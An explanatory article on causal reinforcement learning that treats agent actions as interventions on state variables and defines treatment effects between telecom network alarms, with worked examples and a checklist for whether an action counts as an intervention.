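# Treating reinforcement learning actions as interventions on state variables, and ranking an agent's influence by treatment effects

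## Background: agents, state variables, interventions and potential outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In most of the field, an action is an input to the environment that produces a new situation. A smaller line of work defines an action more narrowly, as setting one named part of the environment, and counts any change this causes elsewhere as the action's effect. The agent's experience is then a long series of small experiments from which it can work out what causes what.

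The task behind the method comes from telecommunications. When one piece of equipment in a network fails, the devices that depend on it raise alarms, and so do the devices that depend on those. The operator must choose which alarm to clear. Clearing an alarm that is only a symptom achieves little, because the upstream fault can trigger it again. GSMA's *Faster Troubleshooting for Transport Networks*, an industry case study, reports that there are millions of alarms a week and that resolving a fault by hand often takes two to three hours.

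*Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a reinforcement learning method for this task and tests it on a simulated alarm network. For example, in the paper's list of true causes for that network, an alarm for a break in communication with a device (NE_COMMU_BREAK) causes an alarm for a failed login (NE_NOT_LOGIN) and another for a lost link in a bundle of links (LAG_MEMBER_DOWN). Neither of these two alarms causes any others.

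Suppose all three alarms are on. An operator who treats "clear alarm i" as an experiment on variable i compares what the other alarms do afterwards with what they would have done if alarm i had not been cleared. Clearing the login alarm should not affect the link alarm, but clearing the communication alarm should make both of the others less likely to return. With enough of these comparisons, the operator can work out which alarms trigger which and use that to decide where to act next time.

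Causes can also be guessed without an experiment. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) presents a generator of artificial alarm storms that records the root cause of every alarm, along with a benchmark for methods that try to find it. The winning rule relied on an alarm's severity rather than its arrival time. Four one-line rules ranked in the same order on 4,539 bursts of real alarms as on the artificial ones. So severity is a decent hint about where a fault lies, but unlike an experiment, it doesn't estimate what will change once the operator clears the alarm.

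### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function $r(s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the alarm task, the state records which alarms are on, an action clears one of them, and the reward is higher when fewer remain.

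A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the reward now and the value of wherever the agent lands next:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

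The agent looks for the policy with the highest value. Usually it does not know the transition function and has to learn from the steps it takes.

So far the state is a single indivisible object, and that gets expensive. Twenty alarms that are each on or off make just over a million states, so a full transition table for one action has about a trillion entries. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this exponential growth and the usual way out, a factored MDP, which is available once one knows which current variables each next-step variable depends on. Cai and colleagues adopt the same structure as an assumption. The state splits into separate components $S_1, \dots, S_N$, each with a meaning of its own, and the transition becomes a product:

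$$p(S_1^t, \dots, S_N^t \mid S_1^{t-1}, \dots, S_N^{t-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p\big(S_i^t \mid \mathrm{Pa}(S_i^t)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}(S_i^t)$ stands for the parents of $S_i^t$, the variables at step $t-1$ that affect it directly, often including its own previous value. If each of the twenty alarms has three parents, each alarm needs eight probabilities, one for every on-off combination of its parents, so 160 numbers replace the trillion entries.

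*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) illustrates the idea with the System Administrator problem, which closely resembles the alarm task. An administrator maintains connected machines, each either working or failed. A machine's chance of failing at the next step depends on its own condition and that of its neighbours, but not on any other machine.

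The product describes how the variables evolve when the agent leaves them alone, so it contains no action. An intervention overrides one of its factors. In the product, the variables at $t$ are also independent of each other given the state at $t-1$, which rules out effects within a single step. The steps therefore have to be short enough that no alarm sets off another within the same step.

### Causal graphs, seeing and doing

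A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If a chain of arrows leads from $S_i$ to $S_j$, then $S_i$ is an ancestor of $S_j$, and $S_j$ is a descendant of $S_i$. For a process in time, we can draw each variable once per time step. All arrows then run from earlier to later, so the graph cannot contain a loop. Cai and colleagues also use a summary graph, which combines the time steps and has one node per variable. This graph can contain loops, for example when two alarms trigger each other in turn. The variables then cannot be ordered so that every cause comes before its effects.

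The same factorisation can hold without any causal meaning. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that the graphs A → B → C and A ← B → C both imply that A and C are independent once B is known, and imply no other statistical pattern. If A is the login alarm, B the communication alarm and C the link alarm, we cannot tell from snapshots of which alarms are on together whether the login alarm is a cause of the communication alarm or a symptom of it. We can find out by clearing the login alarm and watching whether the communication alarm changes.

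What gives a graph causal meaning is an assumption about interventions, which Wang and colleagues call modularity. Setting a variable from outside removes the arrows into that variable and leaves every other mechanism as it was. The notation for this is Judea Pearl's do-operator. If the intervention sets $X$ to $x$, the factor for $X$ drops out of the product and the rest stay:

$$p(v \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{k:\,V_k \neq X} p(v_k \mid \mathrm{pa}_k), \quad \text{with } X \text{ fixed at } x$$

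The conditional probability $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $Y = y$ among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$, while $p(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability that $Y = y$ if someone intervened to set $X$ to $x$. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example from Pearl, in which people who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill, but staying away from the doctor would not make them healthier.

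In that case the illness prompts the visit. Confounders are a harder problem. These are common causes that make two variables move together when neither affects the other, or that distort an effect that does exist. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Recovery depends mostly on age. With the model's one free parameter set to 0.1, treatment 0 is better, because the youngest 40 per cent of patients would recover on it and only the youngest 30 per cent would recover on treatment 1. But the clinic's records make treatment 1 look better. They show that 37.5 per cent of patients on treatment 1 recovered and nobody on treatment 0 did, because the physicians gave treatment 0 only to patients too old to recover on either.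 Age influences both the prescription and the recovery, so a learner who reads the records without patients' ages will pick the worse treatment.

A transition table can be wrong in the same way. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a hidden operating error affects both a stock manager's orders and the next day's inventory. In the manager's records, when the inventory is empty and no order is placed, it is full the next day 10 per cent of the time. When an agent that cannot see the error places no order for an empty inventory, it is full the next day 82 per cent of the time. An MDP learned from someone else's log may therefore be badly wrong about the effects of the agent's own actions.

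In the alarm example, the communication alarm is a confounder of the login and link alarms, which tend to appear together even though clearing one has no effect on the other. This confounder appears on the operator's screen, but others may not, such as a rainstorm that weakens the radio signal at two stations. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two or more variables in the graph. Cai and colleagues make this assumption and also require every variable to be observable.

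Causal sufficiency can fail even when the records are complete. *THP* (2021) presents a method for learning causes from sequences of alarms, which can spread between neighbouring stations. An analyst who treats each station's sequence separately may create unobserved confounders, because the neighbour's alarms are left out of the model. Interventions offer some protection, because setting a variable from outside cuts every arrow into it, including arrows from unrecorded causes. Causal sufficiency therefore matters most when a method relies on data the agent collected only by observing.

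### Potential outcomes

Statisticians also express these questions in terms of potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. For the network at a given moment, let $I_i = 1$ if the agent intervenes on $S_i$ and $I_i = 0$ if it does not. Another variable $S_j$ then has two potential outcomes: $S_j(I_i = 1)$, the value it would take with the intervention, and $S_j(I_i = 0)$, the value it would take without it. The effect of the intervention at that moment is the difference between them.

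Nobody can observe that difference. If the operator clears the communication alarm and the login alarm disappears from the screen five minutes later, the login alarm might have disappeared anyway. Nobody saw what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. This is the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which Wang and colleagues describe as a missing data problem because at least one of the two values is missing in every case. The usual response is to estimate averages over many cases instead, which requires four assumptions.

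Consistency means that the agent observes the value $S_j(I_i = 1)$ when it intervenes and $S_j(I_i = 0)$ when it does not. This requires a single, well-defined treatment. Obesity is a standard example that fails this requirement, because there are many ways to become or stop being obese, and they may not have the same effect on the heart. "Clearing an alarm" could fail similarly if it sometimes means repairing a device and sometimes dismissing a message.

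No interference means that the treatment of one case does not change the outcome of another. Vaccination violates this assumption because vaccinating one person lowers a neighbour's risk of infection. An alarm network also violates it if each station counts as a separate case, because a repair at one station can quieten the next. Defining a case as the whole network at one time step removes this problem but leaves a milder one. An intervention changes the state in which later steps begin, so any comparison has to account for the starting state.

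Exchangeability, also known as ignorability or no unmeasured confounding, requires that treatment be independent of the potential outcomes among cases with the same values of some recorded variables $L$. According to Schulte and Poupart, a learning agent has an advantage here because it has access to the causes of its own actions. They show that if the recorded variables include all the direct causes of an action, and the analysis conditions on them, observing the action and intervening to perform it give the same probabilities.

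Their example is a footballer who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and who then scores if the goalkeeper is unfit. Player and goalkeeper each have an even chance of being healthy. A coach who cannot tell whether the player is healthy sees half of the close-range shots go in. If the coach starts ordering shots regardless, only a quarter will go in, because the player is now unhealthy for half of them and misses. A healthy player who knows their own condition calculates a one-half chance of scoring whether the shot is treated as an observation or an intervention, because both calculations condition on the player's health. Similarly, if an agent clears a certain alarm mainly during bad storms, comparing the average step with that intervention to the average step without it does not isolate the intervention's effect, because the storms differ too.

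Positivity requires that both options have some chance of occurring in every kind of case under study. This is easy to check for an agent. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the probability with which a policy takes an action corresponds mathematically to the propensity in statistics, which is the chance of receiving a treatment given the recorded history. Positivity therefore requires this probability to be strictly between 0 and 1. A policy that has stopped exploring violates this condition. The physicians in the clinic also violated it, because they never gave treatment 1 to an old patient or treatment 0 to a younger one. Adding age to the records would reveal the confounder, but there would still be no patients in the same age group who received different treatments.

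When all four assumptions hold, the analyst can compare treated and untreated cases within each group that shares the same $L$, then average over the groups in proportion to their size. For an outcome $Y$ and a treatment $X$:

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{l} p(l)\, p(y \mid x, l)$$

The left side comes from the language of graphs and equals the distribution of the potential outcome $Y(x)$. For most purposes the two languages are interchangeable. Graphs are better for deciding what belongs in $L$, because they show which paths connect two variables through a common cause. Potential outcomes are better for stating exactly which average one wants to estimate. They can also express some quantities that the do-operator cannot. Wang and colleagues give an example directly relevant to the alarm method, which is the average effect among only the cases that received the treatment. Cai and colleagues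 estimate that quantity and use it to decide which variables are ancestors of which in the graph.

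## Checking whether an action is an intervention on a state variable

When an operator clears the communication alarm and other alarms go quiet, the change counts as an effect of that alarm only if the operator did nothing else. If the same button also restarts the device, the restart may have silenced the other alarms. In that case, an agent that attributes the change to the communication alarm will draw a false arrow in its causal graph. The graph and the ranking both depend on the match between actions and variables, so the match is worth checking before estimating anything.

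### The binary treatment model

Cai and colleagues attach a treatment indicator $I_i$ to every state variable $S_i$ and read $I_i = 1$ as the intervention $do(s_i)$, which cuts $S_i$ off from its parents at that step. Suppose a downstream alarm has a 30 per cent chance of appearing when an upstream alarm is on and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. Clearing the downstream alarm makes its chance of appearing zero whether or not the upstream alarm is on.

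The policy is then the rule that assigns treatments. A medical trial can assign them by coin toss, but a policy assigns them based on the state, so treated and untreated steps may differ even before treatment.

The model also needs an action space with "the same span as the state space", as Cai and colleagues put it. They don't spell this out, but the definition requires every state variable to have at least one action that acts on it directly. If $S_i$ had no such action, $I_i$ could never equal 1, and the agent could not learn by experiment what $S_i$ affects.

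In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the action is one more input to the dynamics. Its node in the graph can have arrows into every variable of the next state, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ can take any form. The intervention model allows only one form. If action $a$ sets $S_i$ to $x$, then

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \mathbf{1}[s'_i = x] \prod_{j \neq i} p(s'_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The two models agree when the environment really behaves this way, with the action fixing one variable and leaving every other mechanism as it was. The other variables respond only from the next step on, once the new value of $S_i$ has had time to reach them.

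The restriction greatly reduces the number of probabilities an agent has to learn. In the earlier example of twenty alarms with three parents each, 160 probabilities described the network when left alone. An agent that can clear any one alarm or do nothing has 21 options. If each option could change the behaviour of every alarm, the agent would have to learn 160 probabilities for each option, or 3,360 in total. If clearing an alarm overrides only that alarm, the original 160 are enough.

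A yes-or-no indicator also omits how the agent changed the variable. Little is lost for an alarm, where "treated" can only sensibly mean "switched off". For a valve, $I_i = 1$ does not record whether the agent opened or closed it, or how far. If the agent opens it half the time and closes it the other half, the two effects may average to zero even though the valve controls everything downstream. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that one variable can have several interventions, such as setting its value or shifting its mean, but makes a similar simplification by explicitly assuming exactly one per variable.

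That work lets the experimenter intervene on several variables at once. Cai and colleagues' notation could also express this, with two indicators equal to 1, but each action in their simulated network targets a single alarm. The difference matters when either of two upstream alarms is enough to trigger a third. If both are on, clearing only one has no effect on the third.

### Hard and soft interventions, and the switch

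A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its causes. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) defines a soft intervention as replacing the variable's mechanism $p(x_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$ with a different one, $\tilde{p}(x_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$, which may still depend on the parents. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, a hard intervention also cuts off the parents, but it may draw the new value at random. A multi-target intervention acts directly on more than one variable.

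All of these rely on modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example that turning on a garden hose does not change how rain wets the ground.

We can draw an intervention by adding a switch to the graph, a node $I_i$ with a single arrow into $S_i$:

$$p(s_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i, I_i) = \begin{cases} p(s_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) & \text{if } I_i = 0 \\ \tilde{p}(s_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) & \text{if } I_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

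For a hard intervention, $\tilde{p}$ puts all the probability on one value. *Quantum causal modelling* (2015), a work from physics, uses a control variable of this kind for both hard and soft interventions. So the action can be a node in the intervention model too, as long as its only arrow goes to the variable it sets.

The statistician Philip Dawid's regime indicator is closely related. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the indicator $F_T$ for a treatment $T$ has three values. $F_T = 1$ means that someone sets $T$ to 1, $F_T = 0$ means that someone sets it to 0, and $F_T = \varnothing$ means that $T$ takes the value it would have if no one set it.

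Cai and colleagues' $I_i = 0$ corresponds to Dawid's $\varnothing$, though it is easy to confuse with his $F = 0$. For an alarm, $F = 0$ means clearing it, $F = 1$ means raising it deliberately, and $\varnothing$ means leaving it alone. The alarm method compares clearing with leaving alone, whereas Dawid's decision-maker compares setting the treatment to 1 with setting it to 0. We therefore need to choose the control condition carefully when we define the effect.

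Dawid's indicator is a label for the circumstances, with no probability distribution, whereas an agent's policy often chooses its actions at random. This makes little practical difference, because one can calculate with the indicator essentially as if it were random, as *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) notes. A more awkward problem is that the arrows from $S_i$'s parents remain in the diagram even when an intervention has disabled them. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) reformulates Dawid's diagrams to capture independences that hold only under intervention.

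### A checklist

In the textbook account, an action is an intervention on a single variable if it affects only that variable and its descendants. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that this definition is circular for anyone who wants to learn the graph from interventions, because we need the graph to know which variables are descendants.

They illustrate the problem with a sealed box that has a row of dials and a row of knobs. If we know the wiring, we may be able to see that knob 3 acts on voltage 3. If we can only turn knobs and watch dials, we cannot tell whether knob 3 moves dial 5 through voltage 3 or through a separate wire. The same problem arises with the button that clears the communication alarm and restarts the device. The login alarm could go quiet because the communication alarm was cleared or because the device restarted, and pressing the button more often will not tell us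 which. We would need to clear the communication alarm some other way, or know what the button does.

So the check needs some knowledge of how the actions work. These are the questions to ask:

1. Which variable in the graph does the action set?
2. Does the action change anything else, other than through that variable?
3. Do the variable's usual causes stop mattering while the action is in force?
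4. Does the action do the same thing every time?
5. Does every variable have an action of this kind, and can the agent also leave everything alone?
6. Does the agent record the state before it acts and the outcome afterwards?

Side effects are the most damaging failure because they add false arrows to the causal graph. If the variable's usual causes still affect it during the action, the arrows may remain, but the effect sizes will change.

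### Hard cases

When one hardware fault raises two alarms, an operator can clear the first alarm from the screen without repairing the fault. This is a hard intervention on the first alarm, and the second stays on, which correctly shows that the first does not cause the second. If the operator repairs the fault instead, both alarms clear. An agent that treats the repair as an intervention on the first alarm, and whose graph has no node for the fault, will record an effect of the first alarm on the second. If the action for the second alarm repairs the same fault, the agent will also record the reverse effect. Arrows in both directions between two alarms are a reason to look for a missing variable.

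Janzing and Garrido Mejia discuss the same problem for measuring instruments. People rarely distinguish a quantity from the reading on a precise instrument, and the difference only matters once someone can change one without the other. Similarly, if every way of clearing an alarm repairs the fault, the false arrow still correctly predicts the effect of clearing the alarm, but the prediction fails once operators can mute the alarm without repairing the fault.

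Cai and colleagues' equations for their simulated network include no faults separate from the alarms. Past alarms directly raise the rate of new ones, so removing an alarm removes a cause of later alarms. But the action appears only on the left side of the transition equation, and nothing on the right depends on it. The equation therefore doesn't specify what clearing an alarm does, including how long the alarm stays off.

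A motor torque on a robot arm fails this check more clearly. If the state variables are joint angles, the torque pushes on one joint without setting any angle. That joint's next angle still depends on its current angle and speed, and the linkages pass some of the push to other joints within the same step. The torque is therefore a soft intervention on several angles. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a similar device with hinged arms, where even someone who can see the mechanism cannot say which variable a knob acts on until they have chosen how to describe the arms' positions. One could treat the torques as the only variables that the agent intervenes on. That is correct, but it does not explain how the joints affect each other.

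Whether an action is a hard or soft intervention depends on the variable. An agent sets a thermostat's dial directly, so turning it to 20 degrees is a hard intervention on the setting, but a soft one on the room's temperature, which still depends on the weather and the windows. If the heater is powerful enough to hold the room at 20 degrees in any weather, the action comes close to a hard intervention on the temperature as well. The size of the change also matters, because turning the dial to 18 and turning it to 25 are different treatments that a binary indicator would record as the same.

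Some actions only make an outcome more likely. Suppose a repair works with probability $q$, and otherwise the alarm's usual causes determine its state. If success is pure chance, the average effect on any other variable, from a given starting state, is $q$ times the effect of a repair that always works. With $q = 0.7$, an effect of 40 percentage points shrinks to 28. An effect of zero stays zero, so the agent can still learn which variables affect which. But a ranking of alarms by effect size will understate the influence on the network of alarms that are hard to repair. The ranking may still be right for choosing actions, since the agent's repairs will sometimes fail.

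Another mismatch in the simulated network is that each node in the true causal graph has 50 actions. Cai and colleagues give the agent one action for each combination of 50 devices and 18 alarm types, 900 in total, but the graph has only one node per alarm type. Alarms spread between neighbouring devices in the simulation, so clearing an alarm on a well-connected device may do more than clearing the same type on an isolated one.

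Janzing and Garrido Mejia show that merging variables in this way can even reverse the direction of an effect. In their example, $X_1$ causes $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ causes $X_2$. Someone who raises the average of the two $X$ variables by changing $X_1$ will see the average of the $Y$ variables rise and conclude that $X$ causes $Y$. Someone who changes only $X_2$ and $Y_2$ will conclude that $Y$ causes $X$. This reversal does not occur in the alarm simulation because every device follows the same causal graph of alarm types, but devices in a real network might not.

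### Problems where actions are interventions by construction

Some problems need no check because their designers define the actions as interventions. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. In a causal bandit, the options set variables in a causal graph, and those variables influence the reward. In 2016, Lattimore and colleagues studied a version in which the learner may set at most one variable per round.

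*Intervention Efficient Algorithm for Two-Stage Causal MDPs* (Madhavan, Maiti and colleagues, 2021) extends that version to two decisions in a row. For example, a doctor might first suggest a change in lifestyle and then, once the patient's symptoms have changed, choose a medication. Each state has its own causal graph with $n$ independent on-off variables. The learner can do nothing, perform $do(X_j = 0)$ or perform $do(X_j = 1)$, which gives $2n + 1$ options. The first choice affects which state comes next, and the second affects the reward, which is 0 or 1.

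Because the learner can set a variable to either value, it can distinguish the direction of an intervention, which a single indicator cannot do. It can also choose not to intervene. Because the variables are independent, observing $X_j = 1$ by chance is as informative about the reward as setting $X_j$ to 1. The learner can therefore study common values by observing them and save its interventions for rare ones.

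Lattimore and colleagues introduced a quantity $m$ that counts the rare cases. Let $q_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq q_{(n)}$ be the probabilities of each variable's less common value, in increasing order. Then $m$ is the largest $j$ for which $q_{(j)} < 1/j$. For twenty variables that are each on half the time, $m$ is 1. If each is on only 1 per cent of the time, $m$ is 20, and the learner has to try them all. Alarm networks are harder because alarms cause each other, and an alarm that occurs without an intervention occurs along with its causes.

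Other versions allow interventions on more than one variable. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) considers interventions on a fixed number of variables by a learner that may not know the graph. It concludes that learning the graph is suboptimal, which is a warning for any method that learns a graph to earn more reward. Bareinboim and colleagues list deciding whether to intervene, and on which variable, as one of the tasks of causal reinforcement learning. Under Cai and colleagues' same-span assumption, every variable is a candidate.

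### Is online learning already causal?

Schulte and Poupart raise an objection to adding causal machinery at all. An agent that learns online, from its own actions, already meets their condition that the recorded state $s$ include all the causes of the action. In the formula for $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the policy's probability of choosing $a$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels. What remains is the formula for an intervention:

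$$p(s' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s, do(a))$$

The same holds for rewards and for the long-run value of each action. It also holds when the agent explores at random part of the time or learns from a store of its own past experience. The agent can even learn from someone else's records if nothing relevant is hidden. For example, an early stage of training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used records of games between masters, which meet this condition because everyone can see the board.

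Schulte and Poupart extend the result to "what-if" questions, which are about what would probably have happened if the agent had acted differently, without using the actual outcome. The average effect among treated cases answers a question of this type, so an online agent can in principle compute it from ordinary conditional probabilities. "Hindsight" questions use the actual outcome, as when a player who shot and missed asks whether a pass would have worked, and answering them requires a causal model even for an online agent.

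I_i's meaning is untouched by this result, because the equality is about actions, not about variables.

The agent can correctly forecast what follows when it clears the communication alarm. Concluding that the communication alarm itself affects the login alarm also requires knowing that clearing it had no side effects. For an agent that only has to choose among familiar actions, the causal vocabulary seems to add nothing to the forecasts.

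The intervention model adds structure between the variables, which helps with actions the agent has not tried. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argues that a reinforcement learner without a causal model can predict the effects of the interventions it deployed in training and no others. In one of his examples, a machine has learned what happens to $X$ and $Y$ when it manipulates $Z$, but has never set $X$. In one causal graph, it can work out the missing effect:

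$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \frac{p(x, y \mid do(z))}{p(x \mid do(z))}$$

In another graph, no algorithm could do so without manipulating $X$. A learner without a model cannot tell which situation it is in.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested the value of this structure on seven random synthetic systems with 10 or 20 variables. Planners used learned models to reject actions that would have unsafe consequences within three steps. Each training action set one variable, but some test actions set two. The score was 0 for a planner that knew the true system and 1 for a planner that assumed actions change nothing.

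On the 10-variable systems, the structured model scored 0.25 with familiar actions and the best unstructured model scored 0.31, a difference within the noise. With the unfamiliar two-variable actions, the scores were 0.18 and 0.28, and the structured model was safer than every rival in at least 13 of 15 paired comparisons. This is the pattern to expect if structure helps mainly with new combinations. However, the test favoured the structured model because the systems were of the same mathematical type as that model.

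Madapathi also found that using the formal do-operator mattered less than applying it to the right variable. When the model learned from data what an action does to its variable, instead of having this built in, the score changed only from 0.25 to 0.26. But when the model learned its own internal variables, and each intervention was applied to the internal variable with the same number as the real one, the score rose to 0.68, worse than any unstructured model. Nothing in training had made internal variable 3 correspond to real variable 3. Madapathi withdrew an earlier version's claim of a 36-fold safety improvement after finding that the model behind it had learned an empty graph.

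Schulte and Poupart's premise fails when an agent learns from someone else's records and cannot see what that person saw, like the football coach who doesn't know the player's health. If the player was close to the goal but didn't shoot, the chance that they would have scored by shooting is zero, because only an unhealthy player would have held back. A self-driving car has the same problem if it learns from drone footage of drivers who were reacting to brake lights that the footage doesn't show.

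Coarse timing can also invalidate the premise. If a car's record puts "braking" and "own brake light on" in the same time step, the brake light looks like part of the situation in which the driver chose to brake, when it is a result of braking. An agent could make the same mistake with an alarm log that recorded the state after the repair had started to work.

The argument also doesn't cover what an agent learns by watching. Cai and colleagues build their initial graph from 2,000 observations of alarms, before the agent acts. A hidden rainstorm could make two of those alarms appear together, and knowing its own motives would not help the agent detect this.

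### Variables that nobody can set

An operator can reset a device but cannot stop the rain that weakens a radio signal. If no action can change a variable, as with the rain, the same-span assumption fails, and it is unclear whether $do(x)$ still means anything for that variable.

Pearl argues that it does, and gives three uses for it. Suppose an action $I$ affects an outcome $Y$ only through $X$, where the effect of $I$ on $X$ is $a$ and the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $b$. In a linear model without confounding, the action's total effect is $ab$. If $b$ is close to zero, no action that works through $X$ will achieve much, so there is no point in developing one. The size of $b$ therefore constrains the effects of existing actions and shows how much a future action could achieve through $X$. In the radio example, an operator could use $b$ to work out the most that a better antenna could achieve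 by strengthening the signal.

The third use is as a step in a calculation. One can use $do(\text{tar})$ to derive the effect of smoking on cancer, even though nobody sets the tar in a person's lungs directly, and $do(\text{tar})$ drops out of the final answer. Pearl compares this to the use of complex numbers. An experimenter can also test the claims indirectly by randomising a variable that they do control and comparing the result with the model's prediction.

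Critics, including the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, object that such variables, like obesity, are not well-defined treatments. In an example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia that supports this view, a town can reduce traffic on a road by imposing a strict speed limit or by improving public transport. The speed limit may push drivers onto other roads, but better public transport would not. The effect of reducing traffic on this road therefore has no single value.

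Pearl would reply that the speed limit has side effects, and that $do(x)$ describes an ideal intervention without any. That gives the expression a meaning, but an agent can't use it to determine whether its own actions are close to the ideal. A reinforcement learner can meet the critics' demand more easily than an epidemiologist can, because it has a definite list of actions and can repeat each one. It can measure the effect of its own way of clearing an alarm without settling the dispute, but it needs Pearl's stronger assumption to predict what would happen if someone cleared the alarm by another method.

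Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose to define causal direction by the actions available. In their example, an urn contains red and blue balls. A player can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and can add or remove red balls. Swapping raises one count and lowers the other by the same amount, while adding or removing red balls changes only the red count. On their definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. By symmetry, if the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would reverse. Two agents with different sets of actions could then learn different causal graphs of the same system without either being mistaken.

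## Defining the treatment effect between two state variables

Once each action sets a single known variable, the agent can measure how much that variable matters to the others. Cai and colleagues define the effect of $S_i$ on $S_j$ as the average difference between two potential outcomes:

$$C_{S_i \to S_j} = \mathbb{E}\big[S_j(I_i = 1) - S_j(I_i = 0)\big]$$

Each alarm is either on (1) or off (0), so its average value is the probability that it is on. An effect of −0.35 therefore means that clearing alarm $i$ lowers the probability that alarm $j$ is on by 35 percentage points.

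The formula leaves five choices open: the value $x$ that the agent gives $S_i$, the control condition $c$, the population $P$ of starting states, the horizon $h$, and the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows afterwards. With all five written out, the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[S_j^{t+h}\big(do(S_i^t = x),\, \pi\big) - S_j^{t+h}\big(c,\, \pi\big) \;\Big|\; S^t \sim P\Big]$$

In the alarm task, the treatment value is fixed because clearing an alarm can only switch it off. Cai and colleagues describe the control as "no treatment", but their definition does not specify a horizon or a later policy. Two people could therefore apply it correctly to the same network and get different numbers.

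### An example with four alarms

Suppose alarm A is on at each step with probability 0.5, regardless of what happened before. It can trigger alarms B and D one step later, and B can trigger alarm C one step after that. If A was on at the previous step, B is on with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.6. Otherwise, each is on with probability 0.1. C is on with probability 0.7 if B was on at the previous step, and 0.1 otherwise. Clearing an alarm switches it off for the current step, before it can trigger anything.

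If the operator clears A, the chance of B at the next step is 0.1. If the operator leaves A alone, A is on half the time, so the chance of B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The effect of clearing A on B is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35. The same calculation for D gives 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25. B is normally on 45 per cent of the time, so the chance of C is 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.37, and clearing B changes it by 0.1 − 0.37 = −0.27.

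These averages include steps when the alarm was already off, so clearing it did nothing. If we count only the steps when the alarm was on, clearing A lowers the chance of B from 0.8 to 0.1, an effect of −0.70.

| Alarm cleared | Outcome | Steps later | Effect over all steps (ATE) | Effect when the cleared alarm was on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| A | D | 1 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
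| B | C | 1 | −0.27 | −0.60 |
| A | C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | C | 2 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| B | D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row would surprise someone who had seen only a log of the alarms, where D is on 54 per cent of the time when B is on and 19 per cent when B is off. The difference arises because the chance that A was on one step earlier is 89 per cent when B is on and 18 per cent when B is off. D depends only on A, so its chance of being on at the next step is 0.35 whether or not the operator clears B. Bareinboim and colleagues would class the 54 and 19 per cent as answers to a question about seeing, and the zero as the answer to a question about doing.

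### Which cases to average over

The two columns of effects differ only in the population of states. Three definitions cover most uses:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[S_j(I_i{=}1) - S_j(I_i{=}0)]$$

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[S_j(I_i{=}1) - S_j(I_i{=}0) \mid I_i = 1]$$

$$\tau(s) = \mathbb{E}[S_j(I_i{=}1) - S_j(I_i{=}0) \mid S = s]$$

The average treatment effect (ATE) averages over every step, and the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) averages over the steps at which the agent intervened. The conditional effect $\tau(s)$ averages over the steps that begin in state $s$. Wang and colleagues note that conditional effects are central to personalised decisions, while the ATT is useful for assessing whether a programme works for its participants.

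If the agent decides whether to intervene using only the recorded state, both averages are weighted sums of the conditional effects:

$$\text{ATE} = \sum_s p(s)\,\tau(s), \qquad \text{ATT} = \sum_s p(s \mid I_i = 1)\,\tau(s)$$

For the effect of A on B, $\tau$ is −0.70 when A is on and 0 when A is off. An agent that clears A only when it is on has an ATT of −0.70. If the agent clears A at random moments, the ATT equals the ATE, −0.35. If the agent clears A on 60 per cent of the steps when A is on and 20 per cent of the steps when A is off, A is on in three quarters of the treated steps, so the ATT is −0.525. The network is the same in all three cases, so the ATT depends partly on when the agent acts.

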